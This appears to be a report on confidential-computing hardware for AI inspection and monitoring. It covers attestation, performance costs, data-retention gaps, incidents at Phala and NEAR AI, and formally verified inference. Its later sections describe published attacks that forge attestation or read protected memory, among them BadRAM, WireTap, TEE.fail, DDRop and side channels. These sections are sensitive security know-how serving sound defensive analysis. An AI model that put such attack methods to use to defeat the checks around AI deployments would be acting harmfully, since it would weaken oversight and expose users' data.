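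Inspectors may object that publishing the program would teach cheats how to get past it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design suggests a partial answer. Its program is a general loader that contains no secrets and receives the model's weights as encrypted data, so everyone can read the code that handles the data while the weights stay private. An inspector could keep its detection model secret in the same way. Gloria Z is unsure how far this can go. Hiding weights may do little harm because they are mostly just numbers in a calculation, but reviewers may find it too difficult to judge software they can only partly see.

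### When the inspecting program is a large model

An inspector might use an AI model to judge whether a conversation breaks a rule, or rerun the operator's own model to check an answer. Large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The measured program runs on the CPU, the main processor, so it has to pass readable data to the GPUs safely.

NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from experiments, patents and the parts of the software that NVIDIA has published. The mode can't operate alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the two kinds of protection then work in sequence:

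- The GPU checks the signatures on its own firmware as it starts. Like the AMD chip, it has a secret key fused into it.
- The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report, which contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. It follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.
- The two chips agree on encryption keys. The virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it in its own protected memory.

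The operator can either check both reports itself or check only the first and rely on the measured program to check the GPU. An inspector that supplies a secret detection model can likewise check the same program before releasing the key to the weights. The program should also compare the weights with an agreed hash, because otherwise someone could load a different model without changing the program's measurement.

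The data must be readable in the GPU's memory for the GPU to compute on it. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package and probe that memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. To test what the computer around the GPU can see, they read about 4.2 million addresses on an H100 through which a computer normally controls the chip. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of those addresses are for. They also found that labels attached to some commands travel unencrypted, and that the timing of some transfers could reveal their size.

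The most important path, which carries prompts and model weights, runs through NVIDIA's closed-source software. Gu and colleagues inferred how the software probably protects the data but couldn't confirm it.

When a program frees protected GPU memory, a security engine on the GPU overwrites it with zeros. NVIDIA's patents describe a reset after a session that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the computer can access it.

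### Where the boundary runs across several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so they run across several. These GPUs constantly exchange partial results, which derive from the customer's text, over fast cables and switches that NVIDIA calls NVLink.

On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and four switches under a single confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine can attest all twelve chips, but to avoid slowing down, this mode doesn't encrypt the traffic among them. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but added that equipment for reading NVLink signals may be hard to get. That difficulty may deter a dishonest employee, but a state could probably build the equipment itself.

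Blackwell, the next generation, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA supports this for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and a customer in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, reports having eight-GPU B200 systems working. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters. An assessor should ask which generation the facility uses, because the boundary can run around the individual chips on Blackwell but has to include the whole cabinet and the people who can open it on a Hopper system with several GPUs.

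The same problem arises when a model runs across several servers, because the data then crosses an ordinary network. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, links 72 GPUs in one rack, but the published benchmarks of confidential computing discussed below cover at most eight GPUs.

### What the protection costs

Published slowdowns range from under 1% to more than 60%, mostly because researchers have tested very different workloads.

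In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made a single H100 switch among three models, so it repeatedly had to load new weights through the encrypted path. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by about 31–41%. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) kept one model loaded and sent it a steady stream of requests. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. Their machine had Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off, so the test doesn't measure the slowdown on a fully secured system.

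In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested up to eight B200s for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, swapped in and out | About 31–41% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | Llama-3.1-8B, 128 tokens in and 128 out | 35–63% |
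| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B on standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | The same model and workload | About 3% |
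| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the slowdown on a single GPU to commands rather than data. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In their test program, which sent about 181 commands for every step of generating text, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, protection added only 4% to the time. Better software can apparently remove most of the large slowdowns, at least on Blackwell. NVIDIA, which has an interest in selling the chips, reports up to 98% of normal performance.

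Inspection may be among the uses with larger performance losses, however. Losses are smallest when models write long answers, while an inspecting model would read a long record and return a short verdict. When Asad and Grunseid cut the output from 2,048 tokens to 256, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. The loss also depends on how the GPUs are arranged. With 256-token answers and 32,000-token inputs, one model lost 14.5% when pairs of GPUs shared part of each layer's work and had to keep exchanging results. A different model, arranged to avoid that exchange, lost only 2%.

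A facility that reruns work from many operators would also have to keep loading new models, as Martínez Ibarra and colleagues did. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights takes 29 seconds with encryption and 2 seconds without it.

Even a 60% slowdown should be tolerable for a facility that opens a few thousand records a day from a data centre that handles billions of requests. The slowdown becomes important if every chip in the data centre has to run in protected mode.

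### Building on hardware that companies already buy

Gloria Z argues for doing that in a report written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that run in confidential virtual machines, to show customers that even the company can't read their prompts. Before sending anything, a customer's device requests a report, checks it and opens an encrypted channel to the measured program, as the operator did in the imaginary session.

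An outside auditor could run the same check on every deployment without seeing anyone's data. A regulator could then require the measured program to do more than protect privacy, for example to pass every request through safety filters and record how much computing it used. Governments could add these requirements to a system that companies are already paying to build and improve, so they wouldn't need to persuade companies to install expensive equipment that brings them no profit.

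Monitoring prompts where they already have to be readable has a considerable advantage for data owners over a separate inspection facility, because fewer records need to go to another building. Gloria Z's scheme would still send suspicious conversations to a second protected system for a decision, and that system's code would need the same scrutiny.

Gloria Z has serious reservations about how much of this anyone can audit. Fully reproducible builds are unusual, and AI software is often complex and secret. Chips are even harder to audit, and letting an auditor into the factory would only mean trusting the auditor instead. Several projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, now publish designs for security chips, and some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and the manufacturer may still generate the keys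 that make reports believable. Gloria Z calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

Customers will pay for protection against a curious employee or a careless cloud company, so the market should keep improving the software, the build process and the speed. But a company gains little by also defending its service against a state that can open the chips or pressure their maker, so the parties to a treaty would probably have to pay for that defense themselves.

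## Checking that the inspection program cannot keep or send out the data

An approved program can keep the data even if the trusted hardware works perfectly, meaning that the chip is genuine, nobody has stolen its keys, and its attestation report identifies exactly the program that the operator and the inspector agreed on. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Daniel Kang (2026) discusses zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers. He gives the example of an approved program that returns the correct answer to a customer but also logs the customer's prompt on the untrusted host machine. This program would still pass attestation.

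Most of the evidence about this gap comes from companies that sell private AI services running in TEEs. In those services, the company writes the program, and the likely attacker is an intruder or a dishonest employee. In an inspection, the inspector may write the program and also has a reason to keep the data. An inspector who wanted copies would be more likely to leave out a password or leave a debugging switch on than to write a function that openly saves every record, because either flaw would work as well and look like an accident. An assessor therefore has to treat ordinary bugs as possible back doors.

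### Settings that the measurement leaves out

A program's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its code. Gloria Z lists feature flags, environment variables (named values that a program reads when it starts) and start-up arguments among the things a measurement must cover, and thinks gaps in coverage are perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. An adversary who finds a gap can change what the program does without breaking any cryptography.

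WhatsApp's system for summarising messages had two such gaps before its launch. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, runs the system in TEEs and hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws in it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

The first gap was a configuration file that the system loaded after the chip took its measurement. A malicious employee could have used an environment variable in this file to make the system load extra code at start-up. That code could have sent every message to a secret server while the attestation report stayed valid. Meta now restricts the characters that these variables may contain and rejects variables it knows to be dangerous.

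The other gap was in the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables, and WhatsApp's measurement didn't cover them. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read protected memory, and the operating system would have given it access. Meta wrote new start-up software that checks the tables' signatures, and any tampering now changes the measurement.

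Trail of Bits concludes that everything a TEE loads must either be included in the start-up measurement or be treated as potentially hostile. Meta measured the tables and filtered the variables. Measuring seems better for an inspection, because the operator can check it by comparing one number, while a filter misses any dangerous value its author didn't list.

An AI model's weights are a setting too, and hashing them correctly is difficult. Gloria Z warns about schemes that don't fix the order of the values, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the model's structure. Other schemes take the hash too early, before the software rounds the weights to save memory. In either case, two models that behave very differently could share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function. Somebody could train a swapped-in model to put fragments of a record into its output, even though the model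 can't open a file by itself.

### Disks, logs, crash reports and caches

Server software constantly records data. It logs requests and errors, often including the input that caused an error, and after a crash it may save a copy of its memory so that a programmer can find the fault. Each of these functions is useful in an ordinary service, but in an inspection facility it would make a no-retention claim false.

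It's easier to check that a program has nowhere to write data than to check that it never writes any. According to Gloria Z, the companies that have published designs for private AI services often strip the operating system down to the application, the kernel and the program that starts everything else. They leave out command lines, remote login and tools for installing software. An assessor can confirm this by examining the files covered by the measurement. The kernel has to stay because the GPUs need a driver.

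The assessor should also deliberately make the program fail. Feeding a system malicious input or making its parts misbehave, which Trail of Bits calls negative testing, would have revealed many of the flaws in WhatsApp's system. The assessor could give an inspection program a damaged or enormous record, or make a GPU stop responding, and check what the program writes in each case. Ideally, it would report only that it had failed.

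Caches are harder to examine because the program never writes a file. While a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new word. These results take up a lot of space. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and in each one it stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to

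2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

or about half a megabyte for every token. A record of 1,000 tokens would leave half a gigabyte of data derived from it in memory, and somebody who had the model could probably work back from that data to the text.

Serving software reuses this memory to save time. In Kang's example, a model processes the medical records of a patient, Alice, and then a request from Bob. If the software reads cache entries left over from Alice, her records can affect Bob's answer. A tool that looks for illegal memory access would not detect this, because the program accessed only addresses it was allowed to use. In an inspection facility, the same mistake could leak one company's secrets into the verdict on another. Restarting the virtual machine between records would prevent this.

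### Network connections

An inspection program needs one connection to receive records and another to send out verdicts, and the assessor should ask why any other connection is needed. Ordinary services have many others, such as those to monitoring dashboards, update servers and companies that collect crash reports. The measured software can include a firewall that blocks connections to all but a few named destinations. A permitted verdict could still hide some of the inspected data, and how much depends mainly on the verdict's length.

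Often several programs read the data. Juraj Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, followed a prompt through Venice, a company that resells access to AI models. Bednar wrote software that encrypts prompts on the user's computer, so that Venice's network carries only encrypted data. A gateway in a TEE operated by another company, Phala, decrypts the prompt and forwards the readable text to a router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU. The gateway checks the next machine's attestation before sending anything, and Bednar verified the chain as far as the second hop. Verifying that such a system retains no data requires all the checks in this section at every hop.

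An intruder could also read the answer on its way back to the user. Andrew Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a flaw that a researcher known as KTibow found in Venice's encryption. The user's software sends a key for the TEE to encrypt the answer with, but this key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites that field on every request. An employee or an intruder could therefore substitute another key and read the answers, even while the program in the TEE worked as intended. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March, including one review by Miller and two by Bednar, without finding the flaw.

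An inspection could avoid this particular problem if the measured settings fixed the keys that may receive a verdict.

### Changes after start-up

Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the operating system's kernel after the measurement could replace programs, shared code or configuration files, and that a program included in the measurement may not run.

Attackers have also used the tools that customers use to manage their machines. On 1 June 2026, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) announced a vulnerability in the company's cloud service that had allowed unauthorised changes to some confidential virtual machines. The attacker had added a malicious script that may have read decrypted environment variables, where customers often keep passwords and keys. Phala advised affected customers to replace the machines and change their secrets. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) dates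 the attack to 31 May and 1 June and adds that the company undid every unauthorised change. If an operator had approved one of these machines in mid-May, that approval would have been out of date two weeks later.

The code that some systems run isn't fixed until they start. Bednar found that the gateway used by Venice built its code at start-up, using a cache that survives restarts, instead of running a fixed binary whose exact code the chip had measured. The measurement then covers the instructions for building the program but not the finished program. Someone who could alter the cache could presumably alter the program too.

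This check should be easier at an inspection facility than at a commercial service. A company that serves customers around the clock has to update its software and let engineers log in when something breaks. An inspection program can start, examine a record for a few minutes and shut down, so the two sides can forbid updates and logins and require a new report for every session.

### Copies made before the data arrives

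None of these checks protects data that was copied before it reached the protected machine, so an assessor has to trace a record back from that machine to the last place where it was readable. For Bednar's software, that place is the user's own computer. In the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, it is the operator's archive. A copy taken from the archive matters just as much to the data owner, even though the inspector didn't make it.

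Gloria Z notes that a machine must not accept data until the relevant parties have checked its report, because otherwise it holds sensitive data before anyone outside has confirmed what it is running. The inspector could also record the encrypted traffic on its way into the machine. Anyone who later obtained the program's private key could decrypt that recording, so the assessor should check that the program never writes the key to storage and that the key is erased when the session ends.

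### Other machines that can receive the data

A second virtual machine on the same hardware can't read a record without the key, but the approved program might pass the record on to it. *Is private inference real yet?*, a web page that tracks the known limits of private AI services, lists a gap of this kind at NEAR AI, which sells private access to AI models. NEAR AI's gateway checked that the next machine was a genuine, up-to-date Intel TDX virtual machine, but its list of approved software was empty, so a virtual machine running any program would have passed. Customers can close the gap with client software that accepts only particular measurements.

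A client can identify the program correctly and still mistakenly send its data to a different computer. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one.

### An audit of six systems

Kang's research group, at the University of Illinois, looked for mistakes like these in six TEE-based systems for running AI models. The group's audit, *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, identified nine classes of failure that kept recurring. Kang describes three of the problems:

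- The verification could pass although the model wasn't the one the user had approved.
- The verification could pass although nobody had checked the settings that control how the model generates text.
- The verification could pass without evidence that the CPU and the GPU had taken part in the same computation.

These are mainly failures of correctness. For example, a user might pay for a large model and get a small one without anybody keeping the prompt. They can also affect retention, though less directly. If nothing ties the GPU's report to the computation, a host could show a report from a protected GPU and run the computation on an unprotected one, whose memory it can read. Generation settings limit the length of an answer, and a page-long answer has much more room for hidden data than a yes or no.

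The same kinds of mistakes recur across a small group of systems, which suggests that they are easy to make. Trail of Bits likewise expects other developers to repeat the flaws it found at WhatsApp. An assessor can therefore search for these known mistakes before looking for new ones.

### Two breaches in November 2026

In November 2026, intruders were able to read prompts at two companies whose businesses relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs), even though the hardware worked in both cases.

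Phala's breach came to light after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. According to Miller, the server the attacker reached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the TEE should have stopped the attack if the company had used it properly. The attacker also needed a way into Phala's network and found one in the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE didn't protect. Kang says an attacker could read customers' requests as a result.

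Miller reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and that this traffic stopped after 11 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers, apparently including Phala.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. Bednar had also found in August that Phala's gateway for Venice ran a development version of its underlying framework, though this may not be the setting the attacker exploited.

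NEAR AI's breach began inside the TEE, where the company runs its models with SGLang, a widely used open-source program. Miller traces the breach to an SGLang feature for updating a model's weights, which can run data it receives as code. SGLang's developers intended administrators to protect this feature with a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, should still have blocked outsiders, but it had a flaw that let an outside request through. An attacker used this flaw to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November.

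NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) sets out what the attacker could reach:

- On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode.
- The attacker downloaded names and email addresses for about 100 users from an internal system.
- The attacker took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't run in a TEE.
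- Logs exposed two customers' access keys.

NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations from its chat product. The company correctly explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside, though customers who chose the confidential mode may have expected broader protection. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that NEAR AI hasn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day, or whether that server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses NEAR AI's machines for one of its models.

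For an inspection facility, the NEAR AI case is more worrying than Phala's because the protection was on and the code and configuration were public. An operator could have caught Phala's mistake by refusing to send data to a machine whose protection was off.

An outside company, teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had even published reviews of dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control features required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outside access. It didn't notice that one of those features could run code, or that the proxy had a flaw. Miller reports that teemoon later wrote that its audits had missed both problems.

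### How much a review can settle

These reviewers were mostly volunteers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, done in 2025 by the firm zkSecurity, which covered dstack, the open-source framework that both companies' systems are built on. Miller also knows of no programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in the software. The parties to a treaty could pay for more professional audits and a reward programme.

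A professional review takes a lot of work, however, and still has limits. Ten consultants from the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. They examined the overall design, the encrypted channels, the safety modules and the software that serves the models, but not the underlying platform, which uses AMD's confidential virtual machines. The review also applies only to the software as it stood at the time, so an inspection program would need a new review whenever its developers changed it.

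Testing also cannot show that a program keeps nothing. A dishonest inspector could write a program that stores only records mentioning one particular company, and it would pass every test that didn't include such a record.

Review is even harder when the inspector won't publish its code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to learn the result of an audit without seeing the program. One TEE compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the compiled binary. Another runs automated audits on the same source code and signs the results with the same hash. An operator who receives both statements can conclude that the running program came from source code that passed those audits.

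The scheme can be no more reliable than its audits, which might include AI reviewers, fuzzing (bombarding a program with malformed inputs) or formal proofs. Imamura's prototype runs on an older Intel TEE and uses Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes. A clean result from Bandit is weak evidence that a program doesn't retain data, because a program can save its input to a file without containing any of those mistakes.

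### Proving what a program can do

Formal verification is the best answer to these problems. Programmers describe the program and the desired property mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the property holds for every possible input, including the record that mentions one particular company. The inspector's motives don't matter, because a deliberate flaw would block the proof just as an accidental one would.

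The idea of combining such proofs with TEEs dates back at least to *Confidential Attestation (2020)*. It borrowed from proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. An untrusted tool outside the TEE compiles the program and inserts checks that keep it within a privacy policy. A small trusted program inside the TEE then confirms that the checks are present and correct before running the compiled program. The data owner never sees the code. Because most of the difficult work happens outside the TEE, the design adds only about 2,000 lines to the software that everybody has to trust.

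In December 2026, Kang presented Confine, which applies formal verification to language models. It consists of two separate systems, Verity and Bastion.

Verity is a service built from the start with verification in mind. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the proofs cover both the correctness of the model's computation and the handling of private data. The central privacy property is that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model. One can write this as an equation. Let *R*(*x*, *W*, *s*) be the response to a request *x* from a model with weights *W*, when earlier requests have left the memory in state *s*. Then

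*R*(*x*, *W*, *s*) = *R*(*x*, *W*, *s*′)

for any two states *s* and *s*′. Whatever Alice left behind, Bob's answer comes out the same.

A program could satisfy this equation and still save every request to a disk. Verity's proofs therefore also establish that responses return through the encrypted channel of the client that made the request. They cover how the service creates the processes that handle requests and how it reuses private memory. Kang's account of Verity also covers leakage through its patterns of computation and memory access, which an ordinary code review might overlook.

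Bastion, which Kang's group developed with Intrinsic Technologies, starts from llama2.c, a compact C program that runs Llama 2 models on an ordinary processor. The group didn't modify this program. The proof shows that the compiled executable can't create, change or delete any file, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program on the same machine.

Bastion's proof holds for any weights in the layout of Llama 2 7B, so even maliciously trained weights could not make the program write a file. An inspector could therefore keep its detection model secret without weakening the operator's assurance that the program writes no files. The text that the model sends down the pipe could still contain hidden data.

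| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A service designed for verification | An executable compiled from unmodified llama2.c |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout |
| Proved about private data | Successful responses depend only on the current request and the approved model, and return through the client's encrypted channel | The program can't create, change or delete files, and writes output only to one private pipe |
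| Proved about the answers | The model's computation is correct | Nothing |

### What the proofs assume

Both systems depend on the TEE working and on the client checking the attestation properly. A proof applies to one particular program, so the client has to confirm that the machine is running that program before sending it any data. Formal verification wouldn't have helped Phala's customers if their requests had still gone to a server in bypass mode.

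A proof also covers only what its mathematical model includes. Kang writes that formal verification establishes the specified properties for all executions that the model of the program covers. A proof about an executable must assume that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes. If the proof stops at the program's requests to the operating system, it must also assume that the operating system handles those requests correctly.

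With Bastion, the program at the other end of the pipe needs particular attention because it receives everything the model writes. Another program has to give llama2.c the prompt. If either program keeps a log, the data is retained even though the theorem still holds. Verity's proofs cover more of this path, including the delivery of the response. But the property as Kang states it concerns *successful* responses, so an assessor would want to know what the proofs establish about failed requests, because ordinary software often writes its input to an error log.

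### The distance to a large inspecting model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 1,700 times as large as the one in Verity and about 140 times as large as those Bastion covers.

For very large models, the main obstacle is probably the code rather than the number of parameters, because a proof that holds for any weights doesn't get longer when there are more of them. These models run on many GPUs at once, under serving software like SGLang that is far more complicated than llama2.c and changes constantly. Prompts then pass through NVIDIA's drivers and libraries, some of which are closed, and nobody outside the company can prove a theorem about code they can't read. Verity's approach would require developers to build a new, provable service for large models, while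 Bastion's would require proofs about existing software that nobody designed with proofs in mind.

A facility could get part of the benefit sooner by proving less. It could treat the large model and its serving software as hostile and isolate them in a compartment with no disk or network. A small program would receive the record, pass it to the model, read the model's answer and send out a verdict of fixed length. The facility would then need proofs only for the small program and the compartment's isolation. A flaw like the one in SGLang might still let a malicious record take control of the model's software, but the attacker could send data out only through the small program. The isolation would be the weak point, because the operating system has to include a GPU driver, which is large and has extensive access to memory.

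An inspector that only needs to classify conversations could also use a smaller model and a simpler engine, closer to what Confine can already handle. An inspector that reruns the operator's work to check an answer can't do this, because it needs the operator's model at full size.

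## Published attacks on trusted hardware and attestation

Proofs about an inspection program don't help if someone can read the machine's memory from outside, or if the attestation report comes from a machine with no protection. Researchers have done both on up-to-date servers, using parts that cost less than $1,000.

These results threaten a no-retention claim in different ways. An attacker who can read protected memory can copy any records it holds during the attack. If an attacker can produce false attestation reports, there is no need to break into the agreed program, because the operator will send its records to any machine that passes the check. An inspector that runs the inspection facility owns the machines, so it has the best opportunity to carry out either attack.

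### Physical attacks on memory

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules and encrypts the data before sending it there. Anyone who can open the server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to watch or alter the traffic. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) tracked which memory addresses a protected program was using, because the processor didn't encrypt the addresses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment, but they built their own for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

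The recent attacks take advantage of how servers encrypt memory. In simplified form, the processor turns the data *m* at address *a* into

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

where *k* is a secret key and E is the encryption function. Nothing in this formula changes with time. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted results match, so an observer can learn to recognise particular values. And if an attacker brings back an old value of *c*, the processor decrypts it normally and can't detect that it is out of date.

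Chip makers accepted this weakness to protect much larger programs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier system for PCs resisted these attacks because it varied the encryption with every write. But Chuang and colleagues note that that system supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server version supports a terabyte.

The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, used a doctored memory module that made two addresses point to the same memory location. The parts cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the module only once. Luca Wilke, who helped develop the attack, writes in a doctoral thesis that it can forge attestation reports and so undermines all trust in AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's chips already checked for duplicate addresses at startup. AMD added a similar check, and its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains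 that the attestation report now shows whether the check has finished and found no duplicates. An operator can therefore refuse to send data to a machine that hasn't passed.

Battering RAM got around this check in 2025. Its interposer leaves memory addresses unchanged while the machine starts and redirects them only afterwards, according to its developers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attack affects servers with DDR4 memory that use AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. KU Leuven (2025), where several of the researchers work, puts the cost below €50 and says maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits researchers from the same team, that it doesn't plan any fix.

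WireTap, also from 2025, is a passive attack. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, its interposer costs less than $1,000 and lets an attacker extract the key that signs SGX's attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that anyone with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection and reading users' data.

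TEE.fail brought this approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues observed a single signing operation on an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date and extracted its certification key, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes one forged report that received Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips.

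The same researchers also took an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer, presented it as coming from their own, and ran GPU work with no protection. This should concern an inspection facility that uses large AI models. Kang's audit found the same kind of gap in systems that don't check whether the CPU and the GPU took part in the same computation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the most serious of these attacks for an inspection. It uses an interposer board that makes writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor keeps reading old data. The parts cost $159, excluding design and assembly. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do everything else through software.

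The researchers used DDRop to switch another customer's TDX virtual machine into debug mode, which let them copy its memory in readable form. They then restored the original settings, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. They also started a backdoored virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a legitimate program, so it passed attestation. Intel offers a stricter memory protection mode that should stop the first attack but doesn't prevent the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on up-to-date TDX systems could read data but not alter it.

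An attacker with a stolen key can imitate a protected machine from somewhere else. With DDRop, the false report comes from the chip the operator expects, so recording the chip's number when the machine is installed wouldn't reveal that the report is false.

### Attacks that need only software

The owner of a machine also controls its hypervisor and may be able to learn a lot about a confidential virtual machine without opening the case. The virtual machine shares caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor, and these can act as side channels.

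TDXRay is a set of tools for tracing which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, down to blocks the size of a cache line, usually 64 bytes. The tools don't show what the memory contains, but an attacker can sometimes infer the contents from the locations used. For instance, software that prepares text for a language model may look up each word in a table, and the order of the lookups could give away the text. An AMD publication, also called *TDXRay*, classifies all the techniques as known behaviour that SEV-SNP isn't designed to prevent.

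A hypervisor can make such observations much more precise by interrupting a virtual machine after every instruction. Wilke showed that SEV-SNP is vulnerable to this and provided software for studying it. Intel built a defence into TDX, but Wilke found a flaw in the part that decides when to activate it.

Programmers can protect against some of this by writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on secret data, and the proofs for Verity cover these access patterns. That doesn't help if the processor itself leaks the data. *SKYFALL*, a paper accepted for a 2027 security conference, exploits a shortcut that AMD processors use to find data in their caches. The attack lets privileged software extract data from a confidential virtual machine. AMD has assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

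Side channels are often slow, which may protect a model's weights but does little for a customer's much shorter prompt.

Other software attacks switch off the protection or steal the secrets behind it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on how AMD's security processor sets up memory protection at startup. The processor's checks pass even though critical protections were never put in place. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

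*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that chained flaws in the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. The signing key changes with each firmware update, but someone who has the seed could presumably calculate the key for any version and so make an outdated machine look fully updated.

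These attacks make a facility's choice of hardware important. An operator that insisted on guarding every server against interposers could still have its data exposed if the inspector chose Milan chips.

### Sending data to the wrong machine

An attacker who can redirect the data may not need to defeat the agreed machine. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, so that a client can check the software at the other end. The protocol must bind the report to the encrypted connection, or the client could check one machine and send its data to another.

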